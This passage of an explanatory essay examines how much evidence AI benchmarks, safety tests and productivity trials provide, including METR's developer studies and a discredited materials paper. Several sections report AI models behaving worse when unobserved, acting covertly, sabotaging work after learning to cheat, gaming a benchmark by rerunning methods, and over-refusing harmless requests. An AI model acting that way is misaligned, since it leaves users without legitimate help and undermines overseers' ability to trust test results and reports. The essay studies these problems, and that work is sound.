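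A claim about reasoning also depends on how the model reached its answers. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) points out that correct final answers can come from shortcuts as well as sound reasoning, and recommends checking the intermediate steps, for example by verifying each calculation or rerunning an agent's commands. But many users don't need to know whether a model really reasons. If high scores on competition mathematics reliably predict high scores on textbook algebra, a textbook publisher can use them to judge how well a model will do algebra.

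Salaudeen and colleagues acknowledge that their framework's ratings are subjective. The framework helps readers see which evidence is missing but doesn't specify how much would be enough, so two careful reviewers could still disagree about the second claim in the table.

### When is a gain too large to explain away?

Some of these objections apply to almost any benchmark result, so it helps to ask how large an error each could cause. Messing estimates that a model's score on Terminal-Bench 2.0 typically shifts by 3.5 points depending on how well the harness happens to suit the model, and that the difference between two models' scores shifts by about 5 points. A 5-point lead in one harness could therefore easily disappear in another, unlike a 40-point lead.

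Harnesses matter far more on ARC-AGI-3, where the choice of harness changed Astra's score by 37 points. But Astra leads Sol by almost 40 points even in a comparison that deliberately favors Sol. Sol scored 7.8% in the Standard harness and would reach about 23% if OpenAI's two settings also tripled its score. Astra scored 62.7% without those settings. Random error can't explain a gap that large, and contamination is possible but less likely because ARC Prize doesn't publish the games it used. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize had good grounds for calling Astra "a meaningful step change" in OpenAI's announcement.

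A large gain can establish that a new model is better at a task while leaving the size of the improvement uncertain. It also can't justify a claim about another task. Astra's lead is overwhelming evidence that it plays unfamiliar games better than Sol, but only weak evidence that it would draft better contracts. A lead of any size may be unconvincing on a contaminated benchmark, since a model can go from 0% to 100% by memorising the answers. The same is true if a developer reports only the best of many widely varying scores.

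A single success can sometimes be enough to show that a model is capable. Wang gives the example of a model that solves an important open problem in mathematics, and says nobody would object that the sample size was one. The model couldn't have memorised the solution, because none existed, and it is unlikely to have guessed a whole proof. Mathematicians can also check that the proof is correct. The success shows that the model can solve at least one such problem, but not how often it would solve others. If two models have each solved a few, researchers still need statistics to tell which is better.

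## When does a better safety test result show a safer model?

No number of safety tests can show that a model never misbehaves, although a single success can show that it is capable. A model that behaved well in 299 test situations may still misbehave in the 300th, so the tests can only put an upper limit on our estimate of how often it is likely to misbehave.

### What a clean run rules out

Suppose a developer sends a model 299 harmful requests and it refuses every one. If the model fails each request independently with probability p, the chance of no failures in n requests is (1 − p)^n. With a failure rate of 1%, the chance of 299 refusals in a row is 0.99^299, or just under 5%. Higher failure rates would make this result even less likely, so the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is just under 1%.

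For n trials, the limit is the value of p that makes (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05. When p is small, (1 − p)^n is close to e^(−pn), and e^(−3) is about 0.05, so the limit is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* traces the rule to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand and works out its implications for safety tests. The paper is a preprint by a single author, but the mathematics is simple and the main figures are correct.

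A low failure rate can still mean many failures when a model has millions of users.

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper limit on the failure rate | Expected failures in a million uses at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 299 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 520 | 0.57% | 5,700 |
| 2,100 | 0.14% | 1,400 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

The second row uses the size of AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, and the third uses the size of the largest of the eight safety tests that the preprint examined. The last column gives upper limits, not estimates, and the true number could be zero.

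A short test is also hard to pass. A model that fails 0.5% of the time is well below 1%, but it would get through 299 trials without a failure only 22% of the time. A longer test that tolerates some failures gives it a fairer chance. With 2,000 trials, up to 12 failures still support a rate below 1%, and this model would pass about 79% of the time. The developer has to fix the number of trials beforehand, and can't train the model to refuse the requests it failed on, run the same requests again and present the second run as a clean test.

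### How many prompts does a comparison need?

Developers often claim that a new model fails half as often as the old one. A test of 520 prompts with no failures is stronger evidence for a halved failure rate when the rates being compared are higher. If the rates are 0.5% and 1%, the probability of no failures is 7.4% at the lower rate and 0.54% at the higher one, a ratio of 13.7 to 1. If the rates are 0.05% and 0.1%, the probabilities are 77% and 59%, a ratio of only 1.3 to 1. Someone who had thought the two rates equally likely would put the probability of the lower one at 93% after the test in the first case, but at 56% in the second.

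One failure in 520 prompts would still favour a failure rate of 0.5% over 1%, by about 7 to 1, because a model with a 1% rate would be expected to fail about five times. The preprint says a clean run is stronger evidence than a single failure at that rate, which is easy to misread because both results favour the safer model. With the rarer failures, one failure favours the higher rate by about 1.5 to 1, so it is stronger evidence than a clean run.

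Comparing two tested models takes more data because both failure rates are uncertain. For 80% power and a one-sided threshold of 0.05, the number of prompts per model is

(1.645 + 0.842)² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)².

For a fall from 1% to 0.5%, this comes to about 3,700 prompts per model, or about 4,700 with a two-sided test.

| Failure rates compared | How strongly 520 clean prompts favour the lower rate | Clean prompts needed to favour it by 10 to 1 | Prompts per model to detect the difference |
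|---|---|---|---|
| 1% and 0.5% | 13.7 to 1 | 458 | 3,700 |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | 1.3 to 1 | 4,602 | 37,000 |
| 0.01% and 0.005% | 1.03 to 1 | 46,049 | 371,000 |

A paired test on the same prompts can reduce the numbers in the last column, but not enough to make the bottom row practical for most developers.

For very rare failures, a few rigorous tests may give stronger evidence than thousands of prompts. Suppose a team of skilled testers can make 90% of unsafe models misbehave, but only 10% of acceptable ones. If the team can't make a new model misbehave, the evidence favours the model being acceptable by 9 to 1. It would take about 4,400 prompts without a failure to get equally strong evidence that a model's failure rate is 0.05% rather than 0.1%. But if the team can also make 85% of acceptable models misbehave, the same result favours the new model being acceptable by only 1.5 to 1. Developers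 therefore need to measure both success rates on models whose safety they already know. According to the preprint, almost none publish even the rate for unsafe models.

Adaptive testing, in which testers base each attempt on the last reply, is also valuable because defences that developers tested only against fixed attempts have often failed against adaptive ones. But a whole adaptive campaign counts as one trial, even if it contains a hundred attempts.

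### Related prompts and unreliable judges

The rule of three assumes independent trials, but many safety tests contain families of similar prompts. If each family has m prompts and the results within a family have a correlation of ρ, the effective number of prompts is roughly n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ). With families of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, 520 prompts are equivalent to about 153 independent ones, and the upper limit on the failure rate after a run with no failures rises from 0.57% to about 2%. Kaplan asked 30 questions in six different wordings each, for 180 prompts, and treated the 30 questions as the independent units. If a model always passes or fails all six wordings of a question together, 180 answers with no failures give an upper limit of about 10%, not 1.7%.

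Collecting several responses to each prompt can cause similar confusion. Anthropic reported that Claude 2 gave a response worse than a standard refusal on 4 of 328 harmful prompts, which puts the failure rate per prompt between about 0.3% and 3.1% (95% confidence interval). But Anthropic collected five responses to each prompt and didn't report how many of the 1,640 responses were worse than a refusal. Each of the four prompts could have produced one to five such responses, for a total of 4 to 20, so readers can't tell how often a user would get one.

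Language models that judge the answers also make errors. If a judge flags a share T of real failures and a share F of acceptable answers, and the true failure rate is R, it will flag a share F + (T − F)R of all answers. Suppose people grade 1,000 answers and find 10 failures, and the judge flags 8 of those failures and 10 of the 990 acceptable answers. The judge has then flagged 1.8% of the answers when the true failure rate is 1%, and more than half of its flags are false alarms.

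The developer can't simply compare the judge's count with 1.8%, because 1,000 answers are too few to measure the judge's error rates precisely. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) derives a stricter threshold that allows for this uncertainty. By this formula, if the judge grades 10,000 new answers, it must flag fewer than about 1.2% of them for the developer to claim a failure rate below 1%. Even a model that never failed would miss that target about 30% of the time, because the judge would wrongly flag about 1% of its answers. Having the judge grade more answers would hardly help, so the developer would need more human grading or a better judge.

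Feng and colleagues show that the rarer a failure is, the better a judge must be for its ratings to be worth using. They warn that their formula relies on approximations that may be inaccurate for rare failures, the kind many safety tests are designed to find. Their method also assumes that the human grades are right, although people often disagree about what counts as unsafe.

### Tests unlike real use

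Even with a perfect judge, a test with no failures puts an upper limit on the failure rate only for situations like those in the test. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* compared two popular sets of harmful requests with 9,089 messages from real users. By two measures of similarity, the test prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real messages. But most real users aren't trying to get dangerous help, so the prompts may still resemble real attacks quite well. There seems to be no large public collection of real attacks to check this against.

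Researchers who test for dangerous abilities usually have to substitute a harmless task for the dangerous one. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, point out that a model's failure on the substitute is reassuring only if any model that can do the dangerous task can also do the substitute. Testers may be able to justify that assumption if they know how criminals would carry out the dangerous task. But Barnett and Thiergart see no clear way to justify it for AI systems acting on their own, which might find methods no human would use. They conclude that developers shouldn't cite test results as evidence of safety unless they can justify such assumptions.

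Safety training can also improve a model's behaviour in the test without improving it elsewhere. Kaplan describes a 2025 experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which a model learned to cheat on coding tasks and became misaligned in other ways, such as sabotaging work. After further safety training on chat-style prompts, the model behaved well in chat tests but still misbehaved when it carried out tasks as an agent, so a developer who ran only the chat tests would have missed the problem.

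### When a model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, makes it even harder to generalise from tests to real use. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) distinguishes between recognising a test, saying so and acting on it. Leading models can tell records of tests from records of real use much better than chance, but that doesn't prove that they behave differently when they recognise a test.

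A new model can get a better safety test result than an old one just by recognising more of the test situations. Suppose that both models fail 1% of the time in real use and in tests they don't recognise, but never fail in tests they do recognise. If the old model recognises half of the test situations and the new one recognises 80%, their measured failure rates will be 0.5% and 0.2%. The new model's measured rate will be 60% lower, although it is no safer in real use.

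The evidence that models behave this way is mixed. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes one study in which open models' statements about being tested had little effect on their behaviour, and another in which such statements made Kimi K2.5 refuse more often. It also describes an experiment in which researchers trained models on invented documents about how safety tests work. The models then got better safety scores without mentioning a test.

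Researchers often search a model's written reasoning for remarks such as "this appears to be a test", drop those runs and recalculate the result. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) applied this check to a difference between two test conditions. The difference remained, and in some models it grew. The paper notes that the judge used to find such remarks may have missed some, and that dropping runs can itself bias a comparison. The check also can't detect a model that recognises a test without writing that it has, which *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes as likely to happen sometimes.

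Kaplan instead compared results on the questions that looked most like tests with results on the others, and found them much the same. That is mildly reassuring, but all his questions looked somewhat like tests. He also mentions an outside evaluator who declined to assess a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation. That was reasonable, since a favourable score would have been impossible to interpret.

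### Training against covert behaviour

In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, reported on an attempt to train models not to act covertly, for example by secretly withholding or distorting information relevant to a task. They taught the models to reason about written principles against such behaviour before acting. In test situations unlike those used in training, OpenAI's o3 model acted covertly 13% of the time before this training and 0.4% of the time afterwards.

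Random error can't explain a fall that large, but evaluation awareness might explain some of it, because the models often mentioned in their reasoning that they might be in a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* reports that the researchers therefore ran counterfactual tests, which compare a model's behaviour when it reasons about being tested with its behaviour in the same situation when it doesn't. Reasoning about being tested made covert action less likely, so part of the measured improvement may come from recognising tests rather than from better behaviour in general.

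Test awareness seems unlikely to explain the whole fall in the rate of covert action from 13% to 0.4%. Suppose the training changed only how often the model recognised a test, and that the model never acted covertly when it recognised one. Even if the original model had recognised none of the tests, the trained one would have to recognise 97% of them to produce that fall. If the original had recognised half, the trained one would have to recognise more than 98%.

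A smaller effect would still matter. If the trained model recognised 80% of the tests and took no covert action in those, its rate of covert action in the rest would be 2%, five times the measured rate. The counterfactual tests can't show how large the effect was, because they concern only the awareness that appears in the model's written reasoning.

Models may get better at recognising tests without anyone intending it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* cites evidence that after reinforcement learning (training that rewards good results), models more often mention that they are being tested, even when the training aims only to make them more capable. A later model could then score better on an old safety test just because it is better at recognising the test.

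### Ten alignment failures and an automated researcher

In August 2026, Anthropic published *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a study in which Claude Opus 4.8 agents looked for ways to reduce ten alignment failures, or kinds of behaviour that developers don't want. The ten included deception, agreeing with users who are wrong, and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safety rules). For each failure, five agents proposed training methods, tried them on a small open model, and used the model's scores on three to five benchmarks to improve the methods. The agents tried 1,601 methods in total.

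The best of so many methods will have an exaggerated score, so results on tests that the agents never saw are more important. Chen and colleagues held back one benchmark for each failure, and in all ten cases the agents' top method beat the untrained model on it. They then used the held-out scores to choose which leading methods to examine further, so those scores were no longer an unbiased measure of the chosen methods. They therefore tested these methods with Petri, a program in which one language model tries to provoke misbehaviour in conversation and another rates the result. The chosen methods did better than the untrained models for almost every failure and length of conversation, and the improvement also appeared in models up to 4.7 times as large.

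Another of the study's experiments shows why these precautions were necessary. When agents worked on a single benchmark for prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the material it is reading, their best method closed 71% of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect one. On two other benchmarks for the same failure, it closed 2% and −12% of the gap, which means the model got worse on the second. Even in the main study, the held-out benchmarks were similar to the ones the agents worked on. Chen and colleagues deliberately chose benchmarks that tested the same mechanism, and a few were separate parts of a benchmark the agents had already used.

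A better benchmark score didn't always mean a safer model. On Petri's scale for deception, where 10 is the worst, the untrained model scored 7.5. One low-ranked method slightly improved the benchmark scores but got 8.1 for deception, significantly worse than the untrained model. The winning method got 5.7, and one from the middle of the ranking got 5.4.

Also, an automated monitor caught the agents cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, mostly by rerunning an unchanged method to get a better score by chance. None of these attempts became a reported result, but the monitor may have missed other cases.

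### Side effects and independent confirmation

Chen and colleagues also checked whether the training had damaged three other abilities, using 300 general knowledge questions, 200 mathematics problems and 200 tests of following instructions. They rejected a method only if its 95% interval for one of these abilities lay entirely below the untrained model's. Scores for following instructions fell for all ten reported methods, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Every fall was within the margin of error, but the check could miss losses of up to about 11 to 13 points. Chen and colleagues say the check rules out a collapse but doesn't show that abilities are unchanged.

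Scores fell in all ten experiments, which suggests a real loss. If the training had no effect, ten independent scores would all fall only about one time in 1,000. These scores weren't independent, because the experiments used only five models and compared several methods with the same starting score. But even five independent scores would all fall by chance only 3% of the time.

A model can easily look safer by refusing more requests. In a larger experiment, agents tried to reduce ten kinds of harmful behaviour at once, and Chen and colleagues added checks for incoherent answers, refusals of harmless requests and signs of evaluation awareness. On a model with 32 billion parameters, the best method that passed every check scored 22 on their index of improvement. Another scored 48 but made the model refuse too many harmless requests. Of the 73 methods they rejected, 69 failed the check for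 refusals of harmless requests.

The researchers checked for evaluation awareness only in the experiments that tackled all ten problems together. That check looked for signs in the conversation, so it would have missed a model that recognised the audit without showing it. In one of these experiments, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Opus 4.8 to a Petri safety score of 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. But Sonnet 5 had been trying to raise that score, and 65% was the best of more than 50 attempts, so this is weaker evidence that the model became safer than the results on unseen tests.

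Anthropic has released the software, so other researchers can repeat the work. Repeating it with the same benchmarks and judges could rule out luck, but not flaws in the tests. Claude models proposed the methods, looked for cheating, conducted the audits and rated them, and these models may share blind spots.

The evidence would be more convincing if researchers outside Anthropic tried the finished methods on tests written afterward, using a judge from another company and measuring its errors against human grades. They would also decide beforehand how much loss of ability to accept, and test enough prompts to detect it. For a model that follows 60% of instructions, ruling out a loss of 3 percentage points without pairing results by prompt would take about 3,300 prompts per version, instead of 200.

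They would also need to train the models further and test them again. Chen and colleagues didn't check whether the improvements persist after extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. A developer who applied such a method early in training would need to know that before relying on it.

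## When should an accepted finding be given up?

People who had good reason to accept a finding may later have good reason to give it up, because the original evidence proves unsound, better evidence contradicts it, or conditions have changed since the study. If the original evidence was unsound, they should go back to what they would have believed without it, which may be that the claim is still quite likely. If better evidence contradicts the finding, they should follow that evidence. If conditions have changed, the finding is still true of the old conditions, but the same claim about the new ones is undecided.

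An accepted finding should be given up once contrary evidence lowers its probability below the level needed to act on it, and its acceptance doesn't raise the amount of evidence required. The employer in the earlier example needed a probability above 25% to buy the AI model and reached 80%, so they should stop paying for it once the contrary evidence has a likelihood ratio of more than 12 to 1. The developer of the safeguard needed odds of 99 to 1 and reached 640 to 1 after two positive tests, so contrary evidence with a ratio of about 6.5 to 1 is enough reason to withdraw the model.

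### The materials paper that MIT disowned

*Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (Toner-Rodgers, 2024) described an experiment in which a large, unnamed US company supposedly gave 1,018 scientists an AI tool for discovering materials, at randomly assigned times. The paper reported that the tool led to 44% more new materials, 39% more patent filings and 17% more product innovation. It also reported that the output of the best scientists nearly doubled, while the bottom third gained little.

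Toner-Rodgers was then a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and two of its leading economists, Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, praised the work. *Nature*, *The Atlantic* and *The Wall Street Journal* covered it. A witness cited it in testimony to Congress. According to Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct*, the Congressional Research Service also cited it.

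Dugan and Lahart describe how the paper was discredited in their *Wall Street Journal* article, *An MIT Student Awed Top Economists With His AI Study*. In January 2025, the computer scientist Charles Elkan wrote to Acemoglu and Autor with two doubts. The technology seemed too advanced for when the company had supposedly introduced it, and he wondered why the company wasn't boasting about such a valuable tool. Later that month, the glass and materials company Corning filed a complaint about the web domain corningresearch.com, which Toner-Rodgers had apparently registered. Acemoglu and Autor took the case to MIT's disciplinary committee in February.

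In May, MIT announced in *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data", but did not disclose what its review had found. Corning and 3M, two of the few companies that might have fitted the description, told the *Journal* that they had neither run the experiment nor shared data with Toner-Rodgers. He told other students that the data were real but that he had faked the agreement to use them. Dugan and Lahart also found that the number of research teams fell from 421 to 221 between two drafts written five months apart.

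*AI, Materials, and Fraud, Oh My!*, a blog post by someone trained in materials science, points out warning signs in the paper itself. Very few companies employ as many scientists to discover such different materials as the paper described. The paper also compared the atomic structures of metals, polymers and other materials on a single scale without explaining how. Its results were suspiciously tidy as well. A study with an 80% chance of detecting each of ten real, independent effects would detect all ten only 11% of the time. Large studies often have more power than that, so tidy results justify a closer look but don't prove fraud.

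Most of the paper's main p-values were below 0.001, but a p-value is meaningless unless the data are real. If a researcher invents the data, the same numbers can appear whether or not AI helps scientists, so the likelihood ratio is 1. Suppose a reader thought it 60% likely that AI helps scientists discover materials, and the paper raised this to 95%. After MIT's announcement, the reader should go back to 60% but no lower, because the paper's discrediting is not evidence that AI fails to help scientists. The reader should also reconsider anything else they learned only from this paper, such as the idea that AI helps the best scientists most.

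### How to read a failed replication

Researchers often say that a replication failed because the original result was significant and the new one was not. This comparison is as misleading as it is between subgroups, and the remedy in both cases is to test the difference between the two estimates.

Suppose an early version of the office trial, with almost 80 workers in each group, had found a benefit of 20 percentage points with a standard error of 8 (p = 0.01, 95% interval 4 to 36). The table shows three possible replications.

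| Workers per group | Estimate (95% interval) | P-value | P-value for the difference from the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9 points (−5 to 23) | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 800 | 1 point (−4 to 6) | 0.69 | 0.02 |
| 5,000 | 3 points (1 to 5) | 0.003 | 0.03 |

The smallest replication's result is compatible with the original, even though the replication "failed". Pooling the two gives a benefit of about 14 points with a p-value of 0.009, so together they are slightly stronger evidence that the model helps than the original alone. The replication with 800 workers per group contradicts the original, even though their confidence intervals overlap. It also rules out the 10-point benefit the employer needs.

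The largest replication succeeded in the sense that it found a significant effect in the same direction, but it too rules out a benefit of 10 points. The employer should give up the claim that the model is worth buying but keep the claim that it helps a little.

If people noticed the original result only because it was significant, relying mainly on the replication is safer than pooling the two results. But if the replication is more biased than the original study, or tests a different model, their disagreement may be only weak evidence that the original was wrong.

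### Sixteen developers who thought they were faster

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by METR with 16 software developers. The developers listed real tasks from large software projects they had worked on for an average of five years, and forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI for each task. When they could, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models, though they were free not to use AI. They completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without.

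The tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The raw averages differed by 34%, but judging by the developers' forecasts, the tasks with AI happened to be slightly harder, and the 19% estimate is adjusted for this.

Before the tasks, the developers expected AI to reduce their time by 24%. After the study, they still believed it had reduced their time by 20%. Economists had predicted a 39% reduction, and machine learning experts 38%.

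The interval only just excludes zero and implies a p-value of about 0.03, so the trial was moderate evidence that AI slowed these developers down. It was much stronger evidence that AI had not saved them the 20% of their time they believed it had, because that figure is far outside the interval. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible reasons for the slowdown and found evidence for five, including the developers' familiarity with their projects and the unreliability of the AI tools. They warned that AI might still help with small new projects or unfamiliar code, and that future models might speed up these developers.

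### The follow-up

METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools, including agents that could carry out more of a task by themselves. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) reported the results the following February in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. Ten developers from the first trial and 47 new ones provided data on more than 800 tasks.

| Group | Developers | Change in time when AI was allowed | Confidence interval |
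|---|---|---|---|
| First trial | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Follow-up, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Follow-up, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The minus signs have confused people. METR divides the average time with AI by the average time without it and subtracts 1, so a negative number means that tasks took less time with AI. But it described the returning developers' result as "a speedup of -18%", which looks like a slowdown. The original group's estimate had moved from 19% more time to 18% less, but *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, says that the follow-up left it "essentially unchanged", probably because the review misread the sign.

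Others made the opposite mistake and posted that the new study showed an 18% productivity boost, a claim Bowley (2026) criticised in *METR’s developer productivity research*. The interval for that figure includes zero, and METR considered the data unreliable. The arithmetic is also slightly wrong, since a developer who needs 18% less time per task completes about 22% more tasks per hour.

Comparing the two trials' estimates directly is more informative than noting that the first found a statistically significant slowdown and the second found no significant effect. If we treat the estimates as independent, the returning developers' result differs from that of the first trial with a p-value of about 0.02, so random error is an unlikely explanation for the change. The returning and new developers' results don't differ significantly from each other (p = 0.32).

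This doesn't prove that better AI caused the change. Only 10 of the original 16 developers returned, and AI may have slowed them less than the others in the first trial. They may also have submitted different kinds of work.

### The tasks that developers kept back

By late 2025, many developers didn't want to do half of their work without AI, so some refused to take part in METR's study. Between 30% and 50% of participants told METR that they were withholding tasks they didn't want to do without AI. METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made both problems worse.

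Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take the same time without AI. AI would save 10% of the time on six of them and 60% on the other four, for an average saving of 30%. If the developer submits only the first six, the trial will measure a saving of about 10%, however many such developers it includes. Random assignment makes the comparison fair for the tasks in the trial, but it provides no information about the tasks left out. The trial will also tend to underestimate the saving if it loses the developers who expect most from AI and their expectations are even roughly right.

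Some developers also failed to finish tasks after learning that they couldn't use AI for them, and one finished none of those tasks. This undermines the randomized comparison. If developers abandon the hardest tasks in the group without AI, the remaining tasks in that group will take less time on average, and AI will seem less helpful than it is.

METR concluded that its estimates were probably a lower bound on the true speed-up. That is plausible, but some of the other problems could have made AI look better than it was. Developers who worked on something else while an agent ran found it hard to say how long a task had taken, and some reported that the quality of their work differed when they used AI. If the work with AI was worse, part of the time saved was not a real gain.

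METR therefore called the data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase in speed since early 2025. It still thought AI was probably helping developers more by then, partly because of its conversations with them. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) later made the stronger claim that the new data suggested recent models "cause material acceleration". The trial alone doesn't establish this, because pooling its two estimates gives a time saving of about 6%, with an interval from 16% less time to 5% more.

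TFD (2026), a blogger, reanalysed the data in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* and also found an overall time saving of 6%. The saving was 12% on tasks for which developers had predicted that AI would save at least an hour, and 5% on the others. It was 25% for the developer who seemed to benefit most. When TFD assumed that half of the tasks and developers were missing and that the missing ones resembled the best cases in the data, the overall saving rose to 20%.

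These figures show that selection could have hidden a considerable speed-up, but not that it did. TFD gives no confidence intervals and chose the one-hour cut-off after trying others, partly because it produced a larger difference. TFD deliberately pushed the 20% upwards, but it may still be too low. One developer told METR about avoiding tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it. That would be a 90% saving, far larger than any TFD estimated from the submitted tasks.

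METR has proposed several ways to avoid these problems. It could pay more for shorter, more intensive experiments, or give all developers the same fixed tasks so that they couldn't hold any back. Assigning each developer to work either always or never with AI would also reduce bias in which tasks developers submit, but more people might refuse to take part, and the trial would have less statistical power. By early November 2026, METR did not appear to have published results from a redesigned trial.

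### Can developers' own estimates replace a trial?

Asking people how much AI helps them is cheaper than running a trial and doesn't require anyone to work without it. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, whose median answer was that AI made them three times as fast. When METR asked about the value of their work instead, the medians were between 1.4 and 2 times. Speed and value can differ because people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. For example, a researcher might build an interactive chart in an hour instead of a week, but the chart might not be worth a week's work.

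The answers were fairly consistent with one another, but consistent answers can still be wrong. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to do so. METR also looked closely at seven people who had reported at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could see the public results of two people's work, and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

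Methods based on records of people's work have a related problem. In February 2026, METR tried estimating the productivity gain from 5,305 records of its staff's work with a coding agent. It divided the estimated time the tasks would have taken without AI by the time staff spent on them with AI, and described the results as an upper bound. As Epoch AI explains about a similar estimate, engineers without AI would have built less or built things differently instead of reproducing the same work by hand.

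The gap between personal and collective estimates can be very large. METR examined internal data at Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, staff who used the company's best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. Yet the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had been rising only 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated the staff's answers as very weak evidence.

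The two figures measure different things, so they don't contradict each other. A person who becomes 12 times as fast at half of their work and no faster at the rest is about 1.8 times as fast overall. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) found a bottleneck of this kind in data from 718 companies. After companies adopted AI coding tools, developers wrote about 30% more code, but reviewing and approving each change took 49% longer, according to TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code*. The amount of finished software did not rise significantly, though individual developers may still be completing their tasks faster.

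### Does a result about one model apply to the next?

In the first METR trial, developers worked more slowly with the AI tools of early 2025 than without them, and they misjudged their own speed by 40 percentage points. The slowdown depended on those tools, so it would be wrong to cite it as evidence that today's tools slow people down. The misjudgment reflects people as well as tools, and it remains a reason to distrust later self-reports. But nobody can correct those reports by subtracting 40 points, because the error may have changed along with the tools.

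A finding about one model can become much less certain when applied to the next. Suppose the office trial, with 1,000 workers in each group, finds a benefit of 12 points with a standard error of 2.2. If the effect typically changes by about 10 points from one model to the next, the standard error for the next model is √(2.2² + 10²), or about 10.2. The 95% interval widens from between 8 and 16 points to between −8 and 32. A larger original trial would hardly help, since nearly all of the uncertainty now comes from the change of model. If newer models usually help more, the estimate for the next model should also be higher than 12 points.

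Evidence that a model can do something usually applies to later models better than evidence that it can't, because developers try to make each model more capable. A finding that a model gives dangerous help is therefore a good reason to suspect its successor until someone tests it, but a finding of no uplift goes out of date sooner. The novice laboratory trial has this problem because it tested models from mid-2025. Any retraining can also make evidence of good behaviour out of date, even if the model becomes no more capable.

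### Deciding in advance what would end a claim

Researchers can nearly always find a reason, such as a different prompt or an outdated model, to dismiss contrary evidence once it arrives. They can make this harder by stating, when they publish a claim, what would make them give it up. For example, the researchers in the office trial might claim that the model raises the success rate by at least 5 percentage points, and commit to the following rules.

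| If this happens | The researchers will |
|---|---|
| They can't show an outside auditor the assignment records and the workers' programs | Withdraw the study as evidence |
| A sound trial of the same model with at least 1,700 workers per group gives a 90% interval entirely below 5 points | Abandon the claim |
| The developer replaces the model | Treat the claim as undecided for the new one |

The numbers would differ for other claims, but researchers need to choose them before they know the results of any replication. They should also set a limit on how many people can refuse to take part or withhold work before a new trial no longer counts as a fair test. For an experiment like METR's, they could ask developers to record each task they withheld and how much time they expected AI to save on it. These records would show how much of the most promising work was missing, though not how much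 time AI would actually have saved.

A rule for when findings expire has to apply to favorable findings as well as unfavorable ones. A developer that dismisses an old finding of harm because the model has changed should also stop citing old findings that the model was useful or safe.

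## What evidence do AI developers and governments ask for?

Some AI developers have similarly committed in advance by publishing the levels of dangerous ability at which they will add safeguards or hold a model back. But tests often can't show whether a model has reached one of these thresholds, so developers also need a rule for what to do when they don't know.

### Ruling a danger in or out

Under a rule-in standard, a developer or government acts once someone has shown that a model is dangerous, while under a rule-out standard, it acts unless someone has shown that the model isn't. American law uses both. A drug company has to show that a new drug is safe and effective before selling it, but for most dietary supplements, the Food and Drug Administration has to show that a product is unsafe before forcing it off the market.

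Suppose a government wants to restrict any model that at least doubles novices' success rate at dangerous laboratory work. The two standards lead to different decisions only when the confidence interval for the ratio of success rates with and without the model includes 2.

| 95% interval for the risk ratio | Rule-in standard | Rule-out standard |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 to 1.6 | Don't restrict | Don't restrict |
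| 0.8 to 2.9 | Don't restrict | Restrict |
| 2.3 to 5.1 | Restrict | Restrict |

The 2025 trial of novices, with an interval from 0.24 to 2.62, belongs in the middle row.

The standard also affects which tests people run. If the government has to show that a model is dangerous, the developer benefits from small tests, because they rarely detect anything. If the developer has to rule the danger out, it has a reason to run large, sensitive tests. But no test can rule out every danger, so a model's opponents could always demand another. Requiring developers to rule out a danger is workable only if someone first decides how unlikely it has to be, which depends on how harmful each possible mistake would be.

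### OpenAI's precautionary ratings

OpenAI rates its models' dangerous abilities against two main thresholds, High and Critical. A model is High in biology if it could meaningfully help novices make known biological or chemical weapons. When OpenAI released ChatGPT agent in July 2025, it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could do this, but treated it as High and added safeguards. In February 2026, it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity, again as a precaution. In August, it said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, was Critical in cybersecurity, and in September it rated the model Critical.

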